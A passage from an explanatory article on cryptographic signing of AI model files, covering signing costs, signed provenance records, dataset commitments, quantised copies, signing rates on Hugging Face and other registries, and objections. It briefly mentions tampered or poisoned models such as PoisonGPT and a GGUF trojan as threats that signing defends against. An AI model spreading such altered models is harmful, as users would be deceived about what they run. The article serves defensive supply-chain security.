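The paper also sets out the objections that other problems with open models are more urgent, that the tools are still changing too fast, and that any workable solution would cost too much. Its answer on cost is convincing as far as computing time is concerned. On a powerful server, hashing and signing took 2.2 seconds for Google's Gemma 7B and 32 minutes for Llama 3.1 405B, which has 2.3 terabytes of files. Once a verifier has hashed the files, checking the signature adds about six milliseconds. To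 the objection about changing tools, the researchers reply that hubs can adopt signing without changing the machine-learning frameworks.

Their argument about urgency is weaker. People who ran the fake Privacy Filter's script overlooked an account name that plainly wasn't OpenAI's, so they probably wouldn't have checked a signature either. Google (2023) had argued that signatures would make attacks like PoisonGPT detectable, because the altered model would either fail verification or lead back to the attacker. But that trail might end at a newly created email account.

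### Signed records of how a model was made

A signature can cover statements about a model as well as its files. CoSAI distinguishes claims about a model's hash, about the process and inputs that produced it, and about its properties, such as a test score. A signature doesn't prove that a claim is true, but it makes a false claim traceable to its author. Users decide whose claims to accept, and can stop trusting a publisher who turns out to have lied.

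One such record is a bill of materials, a list of a product's components, which for a model can include the base model, datasets and licences. *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) demonstrates a group of servers that rejects a validly signed model because of the licence in its bill of materials. A rule like this could help with the licences that change from parent to child model, but only if the bill of materials lists them accurately. Anysphere could have named Moonshot's model in a bill of materials for Composer 2, but it could also have left the model out.

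Training data is harder to document because labs want to keep it secret. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that a lab publish a single hash that commits it to its whole dataset, computed from a tree like the one in Sigstore's log. A function with a secret key assigns each document a position in the tree. The lab can then prove that a document's position is filled or empty without revealing any other document. In their tests, building the tree for 100 million entries took 96 seconds, and each proof took tens of microseconds.

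If researchers discovered a set of poisoned web pages, labs could use this to show whether they had trained on those pages. The proof covers only exact copies, because changing one character in a document changes its position. More seriously, a lab could commit to one dataset and train on another, as the paper acknowledges. A regulator could check for this by inspecting the training records, or the lab could publish a mathematical proof that it trained on the stated data, but no current proof system handles large models at a reasonable cost.

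In *Atlas*, Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) combine trusted hardware with public logs to record a model's history from training to deployment. They tested a prototype on two example projects. Users then rely on the hardware maker instead of the lab's word.

Each later modification also needs a record. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that further training requires a new signature, and that signing becomes rapidly more complicated as more parties contribute.

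### Signed weights and unsigned copies

Most people who run a model on a laptop use a quantised copy. Its bytes differ from those of the files the lab signed, so the lab's signature doesn't cover it. The repackager can sign the copy, but that shows only who published it, and the account behind the GGUF trojan could have signed its files too.

To connect the copy with the original, someone has to repeat the conversion and compare the results. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. The original weights and other input data were available for 148 of them. But none recorded the full conditions of the conversion, such as the compiler and its arithmetic settings, and only 19 model cards named the version of llama.cpp used.

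Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four of the best-documented repositories. Following the model cards, they reproduced one. With two further details, they reproduced seven on ordinary PC processors and five on a different type of processor. The details were the precision the publisher had chosen for each part of the model and whether the compiler merged a multiplication and an addition into one operation, which changes the rounding.

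Naming the tool, its version and the general settings is therefore often not enough to repeat a conversion, but little more information is needed. Turning off the merged operation made the results identical on the two kinds of computer tested, with no measurable loss of quality. A repackager could sign a short record of these details so that a hub could rerun the conversion.

### How often publishers sign

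*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) counted signatures on Maven Central (the main registry for Java), PyPI, Docker Hub (which distributes packaged programs) and Hugging Face. The table shows the results for 2023.

| Registry | Policy on signing | Signed | Valid, among those signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Required since 2005 | 97.1% | 72.9% |
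| Docker Hub | Optional, with a built-in tool | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI | Optional; removed in May 2023 | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face | Optional, no stated policy | 0.1% | 23.9% |

On Hugging Face, publishers signed about 1,240 of 2.02 million changes, and only 296 of those signatures were valid. The researchers couldn't find out why the rest failed because Hugging Face doesn't publish the keys and declined to share them. Each signature also covers only one change, so a repository can contain both signed and unsigned changes. On Docker Hub, every signature was valid, partly because its tool doesn't let anyone upload an invalid one.

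The registries' own decisions had the clearest effect on signing. Signing on PyPI fell after the site removed features that encouraged it, and signing on Docker Hub rose after a redesign that showed more about where programs came from. SolarWinds, one of the largest supply-chain attacks ever, had no discernible effect in any of the registries. The study compares only four registries and can't exclude other causes, but it suggests that a rule from Hugging Face would do more to increase signing than another alarming incident would.

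Those counts predate OMS. Nvidia is the most prominent publisher to adopt it and, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, has signed all the models it publishes in NGC, its own catalogue, since March 2025. In one place OpenSSF describes the Kaggle work as integrated, and in others as a prototype, so its status is unclear. If Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, it will own the hub where signing has been rarest.

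### Why signatures go unchecked

A signature protects users only if someone verifies it. In 2023 Google wanted machine-learning libraries to verify signatures automatically whenever they load a model. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reported that publishers were signing models but that enforcing checks on downloads was still manual. It describes an add-on for server clusters, which Red Hat also distributes, that verifies a model before a program starts, but administrators have to label the programs it should cover.

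Nvidia's *Model Signature Verification* explains that NIM, the company's software for running models, automatically compares checksums, which are short values for detecting changed files. But customers have to install two other tools to verify the signature.

People have little immediate reason to sign models or check signatures. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* cites usability studies in which developers' willingness to adopt signing depended strongly on how well it fitted their tools and routines. Skipping a check usually has no consequences, and a check can fail for mundane reasons. On PyPI, nearly a quarter of the signatures from 2023 could not be checked because nobody could find the public key.

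Libraries also can't refuse unsigned models, because that would block nearly everything on Hugging Face. Publishers gain little from signing while no library checks for signatures. A hub could break this deadlock by signing uploads automatically, or a library could start by warning users when a publisher that normally signs its models releases an unsigned one.

Linux distributions avoided the problem because the expected signer is always known. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, explains that Debian and Fedora build and sign their packages themselves, and the installation tool accepts only those packages. On a model hub, the right signer is different for every model, so the user has to find out who it should be, perhaps from the lab's website.

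### Objections to signing

Signing keys are hard to look after. Problems with public keys, such as expired or missing ones, caused more than 99% of the failed signatures that Schorlemmer and colleagues found on Maven Central and PyPI in 2023. Sigstore addresses this by using keys that nobody has to keep. This makes the login more valuable to a thief, and the short-lived certificates are meant to limit the damage. *No, not RSA-2048*, by Chainguard, a company that sells secured software, describes a flaw in Sigstore that could turn one stolen identity token into permanent signing access. The design still prevents many everyday mistakes, but a flaw in the service affects everyone who uses it.

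Signing also adds work for volunteers, who are often already overstretched, as Lasse Collin was. Automatic signing at upload removes most of this work but means relying on the hub again. Most of the effort may also come at the start. Except on Maven Central, packages with one signed release were about 40 times as likely as average to have later signed releases. Schorlemmer and colleagues think this is because starting is the hard part, but it could also be because the few people who care about signing do it every time.

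A "signed" label, like a verified badge, could give users false confidence. In December 2024, attackers published malicious versions of Ultralytics, a computer-vision package, through the project's own release process. According to Nesbitt, the first of these versions had valid signed records of their origin. The records didn't prevent the attack, but they helped investigators distinguish these versions from a later batch, which the attackers uploaded with a stolen token and which had no such records. Meiklejohn and colleagues warn that such measures could become a box-ticking exercise. A hub could reduce the risk by displaying the signer's name instead of a tick, so that users could at least see whom they were being asked to trust.

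Finally, Sigstore gives power to identity providers. Google or Microsoft could prevent new signatures under a publisher's identity by locking the publisher out of an account. An intruder at either company might be able to sign as its customers, though the public log would help people detect such misuse. The log also permanently links publishers' identities to their models, which may deter people who prefer to stay anonymous. OMS lets them sign with their own key instead. A repackager could use such a key to show that this month's file comes from the same person as last year's without revealing who they are.
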